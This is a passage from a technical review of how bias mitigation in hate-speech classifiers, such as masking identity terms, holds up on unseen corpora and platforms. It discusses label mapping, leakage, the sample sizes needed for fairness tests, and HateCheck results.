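1. Write down what the classifier's users want it to flag. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DefVerify*, provide a useful list of points to settle: which groups count as targets, whether historically dominant groups do, what kinds of reference to a group count (a name, a stereotype, a slur), and which consequences matter, such as inciting violence. For fairness tests, add whether profanity alone is enough.
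2. Go through each corpus's definition and mark every point as included, excluded or not mentioned.
3. Assign each original class to "abusive", "harmless" or "left out".
4. Relabel a sample of texts under the common definition, above all the supposedly harmless ones that contain identity terms, because these determine the group's FPR.
5. Settle the mapping before scoring any model. If a class is borderline, score everything under a narrow and a broad mapping and publish both results.

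Khurana and co-workers illustrate the second step with the phrase "white men are trash". They read HateXplain's definition as allowing it to count as hate speech, Waseem's as ruling it out, and Davidson's and Founta's as leaving the question open. They also found that a dataset's written definition poorly predicts what a model learns from it. Davidson's definition mentions incitement to violence, incitement to hatred and insults against groups, but models trained on the corpus did well only on violence when tested with simple diagnostic sentences. The fourth step therefore requires reading actual texts.

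The third step leaves more room for choice than it may seem to. Three teams mapped the same Founta corpus in three ways:

| Study | Abusive | Harmless | Left out | Abusive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues | Hateful, abusive | Normal, spam | Nothing | 32% |
| Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko | Hateful, abusive | Normal | Spam | 37% |
| Bourgeade and colleagues | Hateful | Normal | Abusive, spam | 7% |

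All three choices are defensible, but their results are not comparable. Counting spam as harmless adds advertisements that may be very easy to classify, which can lower the overall FPR. Leaving out the abusive class removes posts that contain swearing, whether or not it is aimed at someone, and these are the posts a hate-speech classifier is most likely to get wrong. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) merged "offensive" with "hate" where corpora had both, and warns that its mapping may inflate apparent recall (the share of abusive texts that a model catches) on some corpora.

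Some classes can't be mapped at all. Waseem's "neither" tweets are neither racist nor sexist, but some are abusive in other ways, so Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko did not use them as harmless examples. IberEval and Evalita have the same problem because they label only misogyny, so an anti-Muslim tweet in either corpus would count as "not misogynous". An evaluator who treated that tweet as harmless would count a classifier's correct flag as a false positive and as evidence of bias against Muslims. Bourgeade and colleagues accepted this noise when comparing macro-F1 scores, but it is much more damaging in a fairness test because it affects the posts that mention minorities.

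Corpora of implicit hate, meaning hate without slurs or open threats, even put explicit abuse in the negative class. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) relies on recall when it tests general-purpose models on them, because the labels alone can be expected to produce many false positives. Evaluators also can't split a single "toxic" label into hate and rudeness afterwards. In all these cases, they have to relabel the texts or use the corpus only to measure how often a model misses the kind of abuse the corpus defines. Relabelling won't help if the new annotators are biased against a dialect.

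### Detection accuracy across corpora

Researchers were testing how well classifiers detect abuse in unseen corpora long before they tested whether bias mitigation transfers. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained BERT, a pretrained language model, separately on four Twitter corpora and tested each trained model on all four. They reduced the labels to abusive and not abusive. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

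| Trained on | Tested on Waseem | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 87.6 | 53.0 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
| Davidson | 69.3 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Founta | 60.5 | 75.6 | 93.4 | 74.5 |
| OLID | 62.7 | 73.1 | 91.6 | 77.4 |

On Founta's tweets, the Davidson model came within two points of the model trained on Founta, while the Waseem model fell 35 points short. All the texts are tweets, so platform can't explain the difference. Swamy and colleagues suggest that models generalise better when trained on corpora with a larger share of abuse, but Yin and Zubiaga found other experiments that suggest the opposite, so the share of abuse is at best part of the explanation. Another possible explanation is similar search terms, since Davidson and Founta were both built using the same online lexicon of hate speech.

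The Waseem results also need caution because the dataset's makers distributed tweet identifiers instead of texts, and users or Twitter had since deleted many of the tweets. Swamy's team could still download only 17 of the 1,972 racist tweets, so their version of Waseem was almost entirely a sexism corpus. An evaluator who uses a list of tweet identifiers today should count the tweets still available before planning a test on any group.

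Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko investigated whether the topics in the training data caused poor transfer. They trained BERT on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets from the Founta and Waseem datasets. They then sorted the comments into 20 topics using a topic model, which groups texts by words that tend to occur together. Eleven topics, covering 54% of the comments, were specific to Wikipedia, such as deleting articles or citing sources. The researchers removed the harmless comments on those eleven topics and retrained the model.

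| Tweets classified correctly | Full training set | Without harmless Wikipedia-specific comments |
|---|---|---|
| Founta, abusive | 94% | 96% |
| Founta, hateful | 62% | 67% |
| Waseem, sexist | 26% | 30% |
| Waseem, racist | 35% | 40% |
| Founta, normal | 96% | 97% |

False positives and false negatives both fell, which a change in the classifier's sensitivity alone could not have achieved. The improvement was small, however, and the model still missed most racist and sexist tweets. When trained on the Wikipedia-specific topics alone, the classifier flagged many normal tweets, apparently because it classified anything unlike talk about editing as toxic. So false positives on a new platform don't always come from identity terms.

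Fortuna, Soler Company and Wanner (2021) compared four types of model, from BERT to simple word-based classifiers. According to Yin and Zubiaga's summary, BERT and its variant ALBERT generalised best, and broad labels such as "toxic" or "offensive" transferred better than "hate speech". Fortuna et al. could not confirm that the proportion of abuse in a corpus affects generalisation.

In 2023, Bourgeade and colleagues tested five models on six Twitter corpora. One model scored 61.5 on Waseem's sexist tweets when trained on Founta and 86.3 when trained on Waseem. On HatEval's tweets about immigrants, the same model did better when trained on Founta (66.5) than when trained on HatEval (41.7). They suspect that HatEval's training and test sets differ greatly. If so, a model's score on the corpus it was trained on is not always an upper limit for models trained on other corpora. Antypas and Camacho-Collados,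 cited by Khurana's team, found in the same year that training on several corpora combined produced the most robust models.

Newer models have narrowed the gap between performance on seen and unseen datasets but have not closed it. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) found that larger models did better on unseen corpora. It also compared full training with training only a simple layer on top of the model, which takes less compute. The simpler method scored less than 2 points lower in-corpus but up to 7 points lower out-of-corpus, so comparing two training methods on one corpus may miss most of the difference between them. *PersonaHate* (2026), which trains on synthetic posts about 34 groups, reports F1 above 70% on three of four benchmarks with different label schemes.

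These results don't show whether bias mitigation holds on unseen datasets, because overall scores can hide errors on particular groups. If a test set of 10,000 posts includes 200 harmless ones that mention gay people, a rise in their false positive rate from 10% to 30% adds 40 errors but lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 points. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.90 on the combined tweets while missing about three quarters of the sexist ones. These experiments also rarely compare a mitigated model with an unmitigated one. One of Bourgeade's five models, ToxDectRoBERTa, came from an attempt to weaken the link between African American English and toxicity, but the comparison reports only its macro-F1. Experiments that measure both fairness and transfer, such as Ramponi and Tonelli's on four platforms, are much rarer.

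### When an unseen dataset isn't unseen

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model before the test. ToxDectRoBERTa may be an example. Its developers had already trained it on Founta, so Founta was clearly not an unseen dataset for it when Bourgeade's team trained it further on Davidson and tested it on Founta. It scored 81.4, while the other four models scored between 73.0 and 76.5. Leakage may not explain the whole lead, because ToxDectRoBERTa is also larger than at least some of the other models.

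Duplicate posts are a more ordinary source of leakage. In *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that removing exact and near copies left 79% of Waseem and 82% of OLID. They then removed from each training set any post with an exact or near copy in the test set. F1 fell from 84.2 to 83.0 on Waseem, stayed at 85.9 on Founta and rose by two points on HatEval. But F1 fell by almost 20 points on a corpus of rumours, so the mild results on abuse datasets can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

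Duplicates within the test set can distort a fairness measure more than they distort overall F1. If 40 of a group's 400 harmless posts are copies of one popular joke, the classifier's decision on that joke alone moves the group's FPR by 10 percentage points. The evaluator should replace user names and links with placeholders, so that posts differing only in those details match, and then keep one copy of each post.

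The search for copies has to extend across corpora, because corpora with different names and labels can still share texts. Most of HatEval's tweets about women come from the IberEval and Evalita collections, so a model trained on either collection was probably trained on some of those tweets.

Evaluators can also leak information through their own choices. One of the 30-point drops that Yin and Zubiaga reviewed involved a once-leading classifier whose developers had extracted features from the training and test texts together. In a fairness test, evaluators make the same mistake if they add identity terms to the mitigation after reading the unseen posts, or try five mitigations on the new corpus and report the best. They can avoid this by making such choices on a small development sample from the new platform and leaving that sample out of the final test.

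It is harder to check whether test data appeared in pretraining, because language models learn from huge collections of web text and many abuse corpora can be downloaded with their labels. Such overlap could inflate test scores. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022), a model answered 84% of reading-comprehension questions correctly when the pretraining text contained a near copy of the passage and 70% when it did not, though with only 50 questions of each kind, chance could explain the gap. *HateModerate* (2023) avoided the problem by testing only on newly created data absent from every model's training data. When this is impossible, comparing mitigated and unmitigated versions of the same pretrained model offers some protection, because both have seen the same text. However, if having seen the test posts already makes both versions accurate on them, the mitigation has less bias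 left to remove.

### How many harmless posts a test needs

The number that limits most fairness tests is the number of harmless posts that mention the group. Suppose the unmitigated model has an FPR of 10% on such posts and the mitigated one 7%. If each model scores its own independent sample, the number of posts needed in each sample is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

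where p₁ and p₂ are the two FPRs. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means that a real difference of this size would show up as significant in four tests out of five. With the numbers filled in,

n = 7.84 × (0.090 + 0.0651) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,350

and the two samples together need about 2,700 posts.

Scoring both models on the same posts is much more economical. Posts that both models flag, or that neither does, say nothing about which is better. Let b be the share that only the unmitigated model flags and c the share that only the mitigated model flags. Then b − c is the mitigation gain, and

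n = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

A gain of 3 points can arise in several ways:

| Flagged only without mitigation | Flagged only with mitigation | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 250 |
| 4% | 1% | 430 |
| 6% | 3% | 780 |
| 9.3% | 6.3% | 1,350 |

In the last row, the two models' decisions are unrelated, but one set of 1,350 posts is still enough to test both. Two versions of one classifier normally agree far more often than that. A small pilot can estimate b and c before the evaluator pays for the full set of labels. Testing eight groups while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% requires about 1.6 times as many posts for each group.

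Real corpora often contain too few harmless posts that mention a given group. The next table shows what share of all harmless posts would have to mention that group to supply 430 or 1,350 such posts.

| Corpus | Harmless texts | Share needed for 430 | Share needed for 1,350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 4,163 | 10% | 32% |
| HateXplain | about 7,800 | 5.5% | 17% |
| Founta | 53,851 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
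| Wikipedia comments | 144,324 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Only about 370 of the 868 comments containing the word "gay" in Jigsaw's earlier Wikipedia collection were harmless. That would be enough for a paired test in the most favourable case, but not for a test on separate samples. The evaluator can use all of an unseen corpus, though, because none of it is needed for training.

If there are still too few posts, the evaluator can search the platform for more that mention the group and have them labelled under the common definition. Searching by keyword changes the mix of harmless posts, so the evaluator needs to report results on the added posts separately. Template sentences don't make up for the shortage, because a thousand variations on ten templates behave more like ten observations than a thousand.

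Small samples can also make a successful mitigation look like a failure. For a group with 83 harmless posts, a measured FPR of 10% is compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 18%. Finding no significant gain in such a group doesn't show that the gain has disappeared, so evaluators should publish the interval along with the rate. More posts won't remove the variation between training runs. If retraining the same model from a different random start changes the FPR by 3 points, evaluators need several runs with and without the mitigation before attributing a 3-point gain to it.

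## Testing one trained model across platforms

Ramponi and Tonelli trained BERT on posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab or Stormfront and tested every trained model on all four platforms. For each training corpus, they built one unmitigated model and five mitigated ones, and they trained each version three times from different random starts. The figures below are averages over those three runs.

BERT, with about 110 million parameters, is old and small by current standards, but *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) argues that small models remain the practical choice for screening every incoming post because large language models cost much more per text. The bias persists as well. When *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested existing detectors on machine-written texts, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged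 508 harmless ones.

In all four corpora, Ramponi and Tonelli counted a post as hateful if it attacked a protected group or someone for belonging to one. They counted everything else as harmless, including insults and profanity. This shared definition removes much of the labelling inconsistency between the corpora, but not all, because each corpus had its own annotators and instructions.

| Platform | Posts | Hateful | Harmless test posts with an identity term |
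|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 21,576 | 7.8% | 231 |
| Twitter | 74,491 | 5.3% | 448 |
| Gab | about 26,600 | 6.7% | 330 |
| Stormfront | 10,448 | 11.4% | 161 |

The post counts in the last column are inferred. An average over three runs can take only certain values for a given number of posts, and these counts fit the published percentages. They are small enough that a difference of one or two points may reflect only a handful of posts.

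### Finding the misleading words

The mitigations based on words need a list of misleading ones. Ramponi and Tonelli began by measuring how strongly each token goes with the hateful label on each platform. A token is a word or a piece of one, since BERT splits rare words. Their measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(t, hateful) = log [ P(t, hateful) / (P(t) × P(hateful)) ]

It is zero when the token and the label are unrelated. If 5% of all posts are hateful but 20% of posts containing "muslim" are, the ratio inside the brackets is 4, no matter how common the word is.

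They set negative values to zero, because these are unreliable in small corpora, and gave extra weight to strong links. They then rescaled each platform's scores to between 0 and 1, took a logarithm to reduce skew, and averaged the four platforms. The printed formula takes the logarithm of numbers below 1, which can't produce the positive scores they report, so their published code is a better guide for repeating the method. Averaging lowers the rank of tokens that matter on only one platform. The retweet marker "rt" ranks third on Twitter but is not in the overall top ten, while "white", "black" and "jews" are near the top.

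PMI cannot distinguish a slur from a neutral name for a group. Two annotators with experience of anti-hate-speech work therefore reviewed the top 200 tokens, with five example posts for each, and judged whether each token was potentially hateful and whether it referred to a minority. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after discussion. This produced lists of 40 identity tokens, including "muslim", "gay" and "women" but also "guy" and "america", and 82 other misleading tokens, such as "people", "country" and the ending "-ing". Slurs and insults stayed in the training posts because they are real evidence of hate.

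### What each remedy does to the training posts

Deletion turns the invented hateful post "muslims are ruining this town" into "are ruining this town", so the identity term never appears with the hateful label in training. Masking replaces the term with a reserved token, a new entry in BERT's vocabulary that stands for all 40 identity tokens. The model may well learn that this token signals hate, but this does no harm, because test posts keep their original words and never contain the token. Ramponi and Tonelli suspect that after deletion the model relies more on the neighbouring words as evidence of hate, and that masking prevents this, but they did not test the explanation. They also tried both treatments on the 82 other tokens.

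The remaining remedy needs no word list. It comes from dataset cartography, a way of sorting training examples by how a model behaves while learning them:

1. Train a model on all the posts and record, after each pass through the data, the probabilities it gives to each post's labels.
2. Rank the posts by how much those probabilities fluctuate from pass to pass.
3. Keep the third of the posts on which the model wavers most.
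4. Train a fresh model on those posts alone.

Posts that are easy for the model may often be ones it can classify with a shortcut, so dropping them might force it to learn something better. Dropping easy examples had already improved results on unseen data in question answering and some other language tasks.

### Reading the matrix

The table gives the false positive rate (FPR), in percent, on harmless posts that contain one of the 40 identity tokens, first without mitigation and then with those tokens masked.

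| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Twitter | Gab | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 11.26 → 7.50 | 9.60 → 8.26 | 19.80 → 10.10 | 16.36 → 6.63 |
| Twitter | 29.87 → 12.55 | 11.01 → 5.36 | 41.72 → 24.14 | 40.17 → 11.59 |
| Gab | 29.15 → 15.01 | 10.04 → 3.20 | 31.41 → 13.64 | 37.68 → 13.04 |
| Stormfront | 17.89 → 14.43 | 5.58 → 4.32 | 25.56 → 18.28 | 15.73 → 9.94 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the in-corpus results, and the other twelve cells show the direct transfer results. The difference between the two numbers in a cell is the mitigation gain, which is the safest comparison in the table.

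Comparisons across a row are harder to interpret because the test posts change and some are easier to classify. In the Twitter column, all four unmitigated models have an FPR between 5.58% and 11.01%, although their training data were very different. The Twitter-trained model's low FPR on tweets is therefore probably due in large part to the tweets being easier, and is weak evidence that the model is sound.

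Comparisons down a column keep the test posts fixed and show how much the training corpus matters. On Gab, the unmitigated Reddit-trained model has a lower FPR (19.80%) than the Twitter-trained model with masking, and a higher macro-F1 (68.24 against 65.07). For a site like Gab, choosing the Reddit corpus would have helped more than masking the Twitter one, and doing both would have helped most. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, likewise found that some corpora make better training data than others. Matrices that report only detection scores, such as the five-dataset one in *PEACE* (2023), can't show whether the better corpus is also fairer.

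Masking lowered the FPR in all sixteen cells. The average fell by half on unseen platforms, from 23.62% to 11.80%, and by slightly less than half in-corpus, from 17.35% to 9.11%. By this measure, the gain carried over well to unseen platforms.

Some results were weaker than the averages. Masking cut the Stormfront-trained model's false positive rate by only 19% to 28% on the other platforms. The Reddit-trained model's gain on tweets was 1.34 points, or about six of the 448 posts, which is less than the variation between training runs.

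### The model trained on tweets

In the Twitter row, the unmitigated model performs much worse on other platforms than on its own. The relative gain is the mitigation gain divided by the unmitigated FPR. On Reddit, for example, it is (29.87 − 12.55) / 29.87, or 58%.

| Tested on | Mitigation gain, points | Relative gain | Macro-F1 without → with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (in-corpus) | 5.65 | 51% | 68.83 → 66.72 |
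| Reddit | 17.32 | 58% | 60.61 → 57.72 |
| Gab | 17.58 | 42% | 65.95 → 65.07 |
| Stormfront | 28.58 | 71% | 67.68 → 63.13 |

The gain from masking, in points, is three to five times as large on the unseen platforms as on Twitter, mostly because there was more bias to remove there. The relative gains are closer together, which suggests that masking works about equally well on Twitter and the unseen platforms. Some of the differences in relative gain may come from the mix of harmless posts on each platform.

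Bias mitigation can transfer to a new platform and still leave a classifier that makes too many errors to use. On Gab, the masked model wrongly flags about 80 of the 330 harmless posts with identity terms. Its FPR of 24.14% is more than twice the unmitigated model's FPR on tweets (11.01%). Someone who had seen only the in-corpus results would expect a rate of around 5%.

### Remedies that failed

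Keeping only the posts on which the model wavers made the Twitter-trained model more biased, on its own platform and on the other three. Ramponi and Tonelli repeated the filtering with milder and harsher cuts:

| Training tweets kept | FPR on Twitter | Reddit | Gab | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.01 | 29.87 | 41.72 | 40.17 |
| Half | 12.05 | 35.64 | 46.87 | 48.03 |
| A third | 14.66 | 38.96 | 52.53 | 53.00 |
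| A quarter | 15.77 | 40.98 | 53.64 | 59.83 |

The FPR rose on every platform as more tweets were discarded, so the increase is unlikely to be an accident of one run. One possible reason is that the easy tweets include many ordinary mentions of minorities, which the model needs to learn that such mentions are usually harmless.

The same filter, keeping a third of the posts, lowered the Gab-trained model's FPR on all four platforms, for example from 37.68% to 31.88% on Stormfront. But filtering raised the FPR in seven of the twelve combinations of training corpus and unseen platform, so a study that trained only on Gab posts would have overstated how well the method transfers. An earlier study of the Twitter corpus, which looked at dialect as well as identity terms, also found that filtering gave mixed results.

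Deleting identity terms did better, with an average FPR of 17.20% on unseen platforms, but masking beat it in every cell of the matrix. For the Stormfront-trained model, deletion raised the FPR from 17.89% to 20.06% on Reddit and from 5.58% to 7.29% on Twitter. The paper's text mentions only one exception to the general improvement, but its table shows these two. The increases amount to about five and eight posts, respectively, and repeated runs vary by similar amounts, so they don't prove that deletion does harm. But deletion had hardly helped this model in-corpus either (15.73% to 15.32%), which was a sign that it might not help on other platforms.

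Deleting or masking the 82 other tokens achieved little. Deleting them raised the Twitter-trained model's FPR on all four platforms, to 54.24% on Stormfront. Masking them left the average FPR on unseen platforms almost unchanged, at 23.16%. Average macro-F1 on unseen platforms went from 63.98 to 63.90 with either treatment, although Ramponi and Tonelli had expected both to help the models detect hate there. The list may have been unsuitable for this purpose, since the averaging had already removed platform-specific tokens like "rt".

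### What masking cost

Masking identity terms reduced macro-F1 by 1.26 points in-corpus and 1.95 points on unseen platforms, on average. The largest loss, 6.10 points, was for the Reddit-trained model on Stormfront. Ramponi and Tonelli conclude that fairness comes at the cost of robustness. These losses look modest, but F1 combines two kinds of error that moved in opposite directions. For the hateful class, F1 is

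F1(hateful) = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of hateful posts the model catches, FP the number of harmless posts it flags and FN the number of hateful posts it misses. Fewer false positives push F1 up. If F1 falls anyway, the model has very probably begun to miss more hate.

Ramponi and Tonelli report no false negative rate (FNR), but their figures allow a rough estimate for the Twitter-trained model on Stormfront, where the test set has about 119 hateful and 926 harmless posts. Masking cut the false positives among posts with identity terms from about 65 to 19. If both versions of the model also flagged 40 harmless posts without identity terms, the published F1 scores imply that the model missed about 56 hateful posts before masking and 83 afterwards, so its FNR rose from 47% to 70%. Assuming 0 such posts instead of 40 gives an increase of 20 points, and assuming 100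 gives 28 points.

The estimate assumes that masking has little effect on posts without identity terms. If masking caused no extra missed hate, it must have more than tripled the false positives among those posts to lower F1 this much, and there is no obvious reason why it would. If the estimate is about right, FPR on Stormfront fell partly because the classifier became less sensitive. Retuning both models' thresholds to the same FNR would show how much of the drop this explains.

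### How unseen the other platforms were

The other platforms were not strictly unseen, because their training posts helped to produce the word lists. This probably affected the Twitter-trained model's results. None of the ten tokens most strongly tied to hate on Twitter is a neutral identity term, whereas Gab's ten include "jews", "islam" and "muslim". A team with only tweets might have produced a shorter or different list and had less success on Gab.

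Ramponi and Tonelli also chose their training settings by average macro-F1 on development posts from all four platforms. This is a smaller problem because it should help the mitigated and unmitigated models about equally.

The same 40 tokens also determine which posts the test counts. A harmless post about Roma people counts toward the FPR only if it contains a listed word, so the results provide little evidence about groups that the annotators' list omits. The paper also doesn't split the FPR by group. Masking could have helped posts about women a great deal and posts about Muslims hardly at all, and the average would not show the difference.

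A stricter test would build the list from three platforms, train on one of them and test on the fourth, then repeat this with each platform held out in turn. A test that imitates a team with only one corpus should build the list from the training corpus alone. Either version should report both FNR and FPR, overall and for each group with enough posts.

The experiment also covers only English. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) builds a similar matrix for 14 languages, but it studies how well detection transfers, not bias mitigation. A masked model has learned nothing new about the masked words, so further training on a platform's own posts could easily teach it the old association.

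### Later tests of masking

Later studies have repeated parts of this experiment with less encouraging results. In *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried masking on the same Twitter corpus and found that it reduced bias less than almost all the other methods they compared. They attribute this to the masked words still appearing in the test posts, where BERT can still use the associations it learned for them in pretraining.

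That is plausible, but it applies equally to Ramponi and Tonelli's models, and masking halved their false positive rate on the same platform. Differences in set-up may matter more. Lu and colleagues counted both abusive and hateful tweets as toxic, and they used a different word list, which also covers slurs and swearwords. They also tested on 6,000 artificial sentences from outside Twitter but reported only accuracy and F1. Both improved with debiasing, but these measures don't show whether any reduction in bias transferred.

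Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, replaced the hand-made list with an automatic one. They hid every token whose pointwise mutual information with an identity label exceeded a cutoff, 751 words in total, and trained on 100,000 comments from Civil Comments. The list included "world", "religious" and "europe" as well as "muslim". F1 for the toxic class fell from 0.64 to 0.55 in-corpus and from an average of 0.61 to 0.56 on nine other corpora. It fell from 0.63 to 0.51 on Stormfront but did not change on Davidson's tweets. They trained each model only once and did not measure false positive rates, so the experiment mainly shows how much an indiscriminate list can reduce F1.

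Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search more selectively. A language model reads unlabelled training comments and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small test a computer can run, such as whether a comment contains a word for a religion. Removing duplicates and checking the patterns statistically on two separate parts of the data reduced 1,695 candidates to 10. To find out whether a classifier uses a pattern, they have a language model rewrite comments without it while trying to preserve their meaning, then measure how much the toxicity score changes.

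Six of the ten patterns contain identity terms, covering six of the eight groups in the Civil Comments benchmark (all except men and women). The ten tokens with the highest PMI were all insults. This comparison is slightly unfair to PMI, since Ramponi and Tonelli's annotators looked through 200 tokens. UNMASK's most influential pattern was also a list of insults, such as "idiot" and "stupid", which those annotators had deliberately left alone. The rewriting step can show that a classifier relies on a word, but a person still has to judge whether that reliance is appropriate.

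Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to form balanced groups of comments and retrained BERT's final layer on them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 68.2% for PMI tokens that had passed the same statistical checks.

Another mitigation trains the classifier alongside a simple model that is given only the patterns. With this method, UNMASK did worse than PMI (66.0% against 69.3%). For all eight groups, the classifier became more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones. Masking seems to have had the same effect on Stormfront, reducing false positives but adding false negatives. These figures come from Civil Comments' own test split, so they don't show how either error rate would change on another platform.

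## Separating a failed fix from a change in the test content

Ramponi and Tonelli trained a classifier on Twitter data with identity terms masked. It wrongly flagged 24% of harmless Gab posts containing identity terms, but only about 5% of harmless tweets containing them. The mitigation may have partly failed on Gab, so that words like "Muslim" still make the model more likely to flag a post there. Or such words may have the same effect on both platforms, and Gab's harmless posts about Muslims may be harder to distinguish from hate because more of them quote hate speech, argue against it or contain swearing. Both explanations fit the higher false positive rate, but the first would require a different mitigation and the second more training examples of the difficult kinds of post.

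Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in *Lost in Moderation*. They point out that comparing error rates between groups assumes that every group's texts are equally hard to classify and equally reliably labelled. They therefore also replaced minority identity terms with terms for dominant groups, kept the rest of each text the same, and measured how much the score changed. Garg and colleagues call a model's robustness to such swaps counterfactual token fairness.

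One of Google's services had extreme false positive rates on texts about Muslims, so Hartmann and colleagues expected the swap to lower its scores a great deal, but it didn't. They suggest that related words such as "Islam", which the swap left in place, may have caused the errors, but they did not test this. The word "gay", in contrast, raised scores by itself, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

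Swapping identity terms doesn't work in every text, because the swap can make the text more toxic. Garg and colleagues give the example of changing "black power" to "white power", which is more likely to be toxic. Harmless posts to test can also be scarce. When Hartmann and colleagues searched HateXplain for their identity terms, 85% of the sentences they found were labeled as hate.

### What HateCheck holds fixed

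Template sentences avoid this shortage, and *HateCheck* covers many more kinds of sentence than Dixon and colleagues' early templates. Its makers reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate. They listed 59 abilities that a detector should have and kept 29, which they call functions, that they could test with clear-cut sentences. Eighteen functions concern forms of hate, such as threats or slurs, and eleven concern harmless texts that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants", the counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

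The suite has 3,728 cases, 1,165 of them harmless. Its templates cover women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each case, and the makers removed any for which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

The table shows the FPR on six of the harmless functions for two BERT models, one trained on Davidson and one on Founta, and for Perspective as of December 2020.

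| Harmless function | Example | Cases | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention | "I live with two immigrants." | 126 | 79% | 41% | 16% |
| Positive statement | "Immigrants are great." | 189 | 78% | 47% | 46% |
| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die." | 133 | 87% | 88% | 96% |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 173 | 73% | 67% | 84% |
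| Reclaimed slur | A speaker proudly applies a slur to themselves | 81 | 60% | 67% | 72% |
| Untargeted profanity | Swearing about a forgotten set of keys | 100 | 1% | 0% | 2% |

A mitigation that weakens the link between identity terms and hate should lower the values in the first two rows. It may do little for negated or quoted hate, where the rest of the sentence also looks hateful. It can therefore seem to fail on a corpus with many posts that argue against hate.

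*HateCheck* also allows a fair comparison between groups, because 421 of its templates exist for all seven. On these, the Davidson-trained model was right 35% of the time for women and between 69% and 74% for each of the other groups. Harder sentences can't explain that gap, since the templates are the same. Perspective scored about 80% for every group, but a model that flagged everything would score 77%, because 325 of the 421 templates are hateful. Fairness tests that use the suite should therefore report FPR and false negative rate (FNR) separately.

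That leaves only 96 harmless templates per group. If a model flags about 10% of them, the 95% interval extends roughly 6 points either way, so the suite can detect a large mitigation gain for one group but not a 3-point gain.

### What constructed sentences leave out

*HateCheck*'s makers warn that the suite has only "negative predictive power". Failing a function reveals a weakness, while passing it shows only that the model lacks that particular weakness. The cases average nine words, use general vocabulary and come without a conversation around them. (*HateCheck* does include reclaimed slurs, which *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), its counterpart for ten other languages, leaves out.)

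*HateDay* reports average precision, which summarises how many of the top-scoring texts are truly hateful. Across the models and languages tested, it was 87.2% on *HateCheck*, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on a random day of tweets. Much of the fall comes from hate being rarer in the tweets, so the fall does not measure how much worse the models are at recognising hate in real tweets. Random scoring would give an average precision of about 69% on *HateCheck*, where most cases are hateful, and about 0.7% on the random tweets.

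The high-scoring harmless tweets are more informative. Some mention hate speech without endorsing it, much like *HateCheck*'s quotations. Others are replies that make little sense without the message they answer, and *HateCheck* has no tests for such replies.

### Training on minimal edits

The risk of relying on one kind of test is clearest for counterfactually augmented data, a mitigation that also uses paired sentences, but in training. It consists of training texts with minimal edits that flip their label. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) give the sexist sentence "Females should not commentate on sport", which an annotator made harmless by replacing "Females" with "AI". Because the rest of the sentence now appears once with each label, the model cannot use it to predict sexism.

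However, the edited word becomes stronger evidence of the label. In this pair, "Females" appears only in the sexist version, so the model may learn that the word itself signals sexism. Sen and colleagues call edits to the gender or identity word "construct-driven" because they directly change what the classifier is meant to detect. They call other edits, such as adding "not", "construct-agnostic". Of the sexism edits, 79% changed a gender word. Only 23% of the hate-speech edits changed an identity word, while 55% changed an emotional word, such as "hate" to "love".

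In that first paper, training on edits lowered macro-F1 on the training corpus and raised it on unseen data. BERT's macro-F1 for sexism detection fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on the training corpus but rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on an unseen one. A reader could easily take this as evidence that the model had stopped relying on misleading words.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, then compared false positives from models trained only on original texts with those from models trained after edited texts had replaced some of the originals. Edited texts made up about half of the training data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. The sexism edits were all harmless, because nobody had edited harmless texts into sexist ones. The models were tested on unseen real tweets containing identity terms (865 harmless, 625 hateful) or gender words (1,046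 harmless, 1,178 sexist), and on *HateCheck*, which was cut down to 509 cases about women for the sexism models. The table gives BERT's results without and with edits.

| Task and test set | Macro-F1 | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
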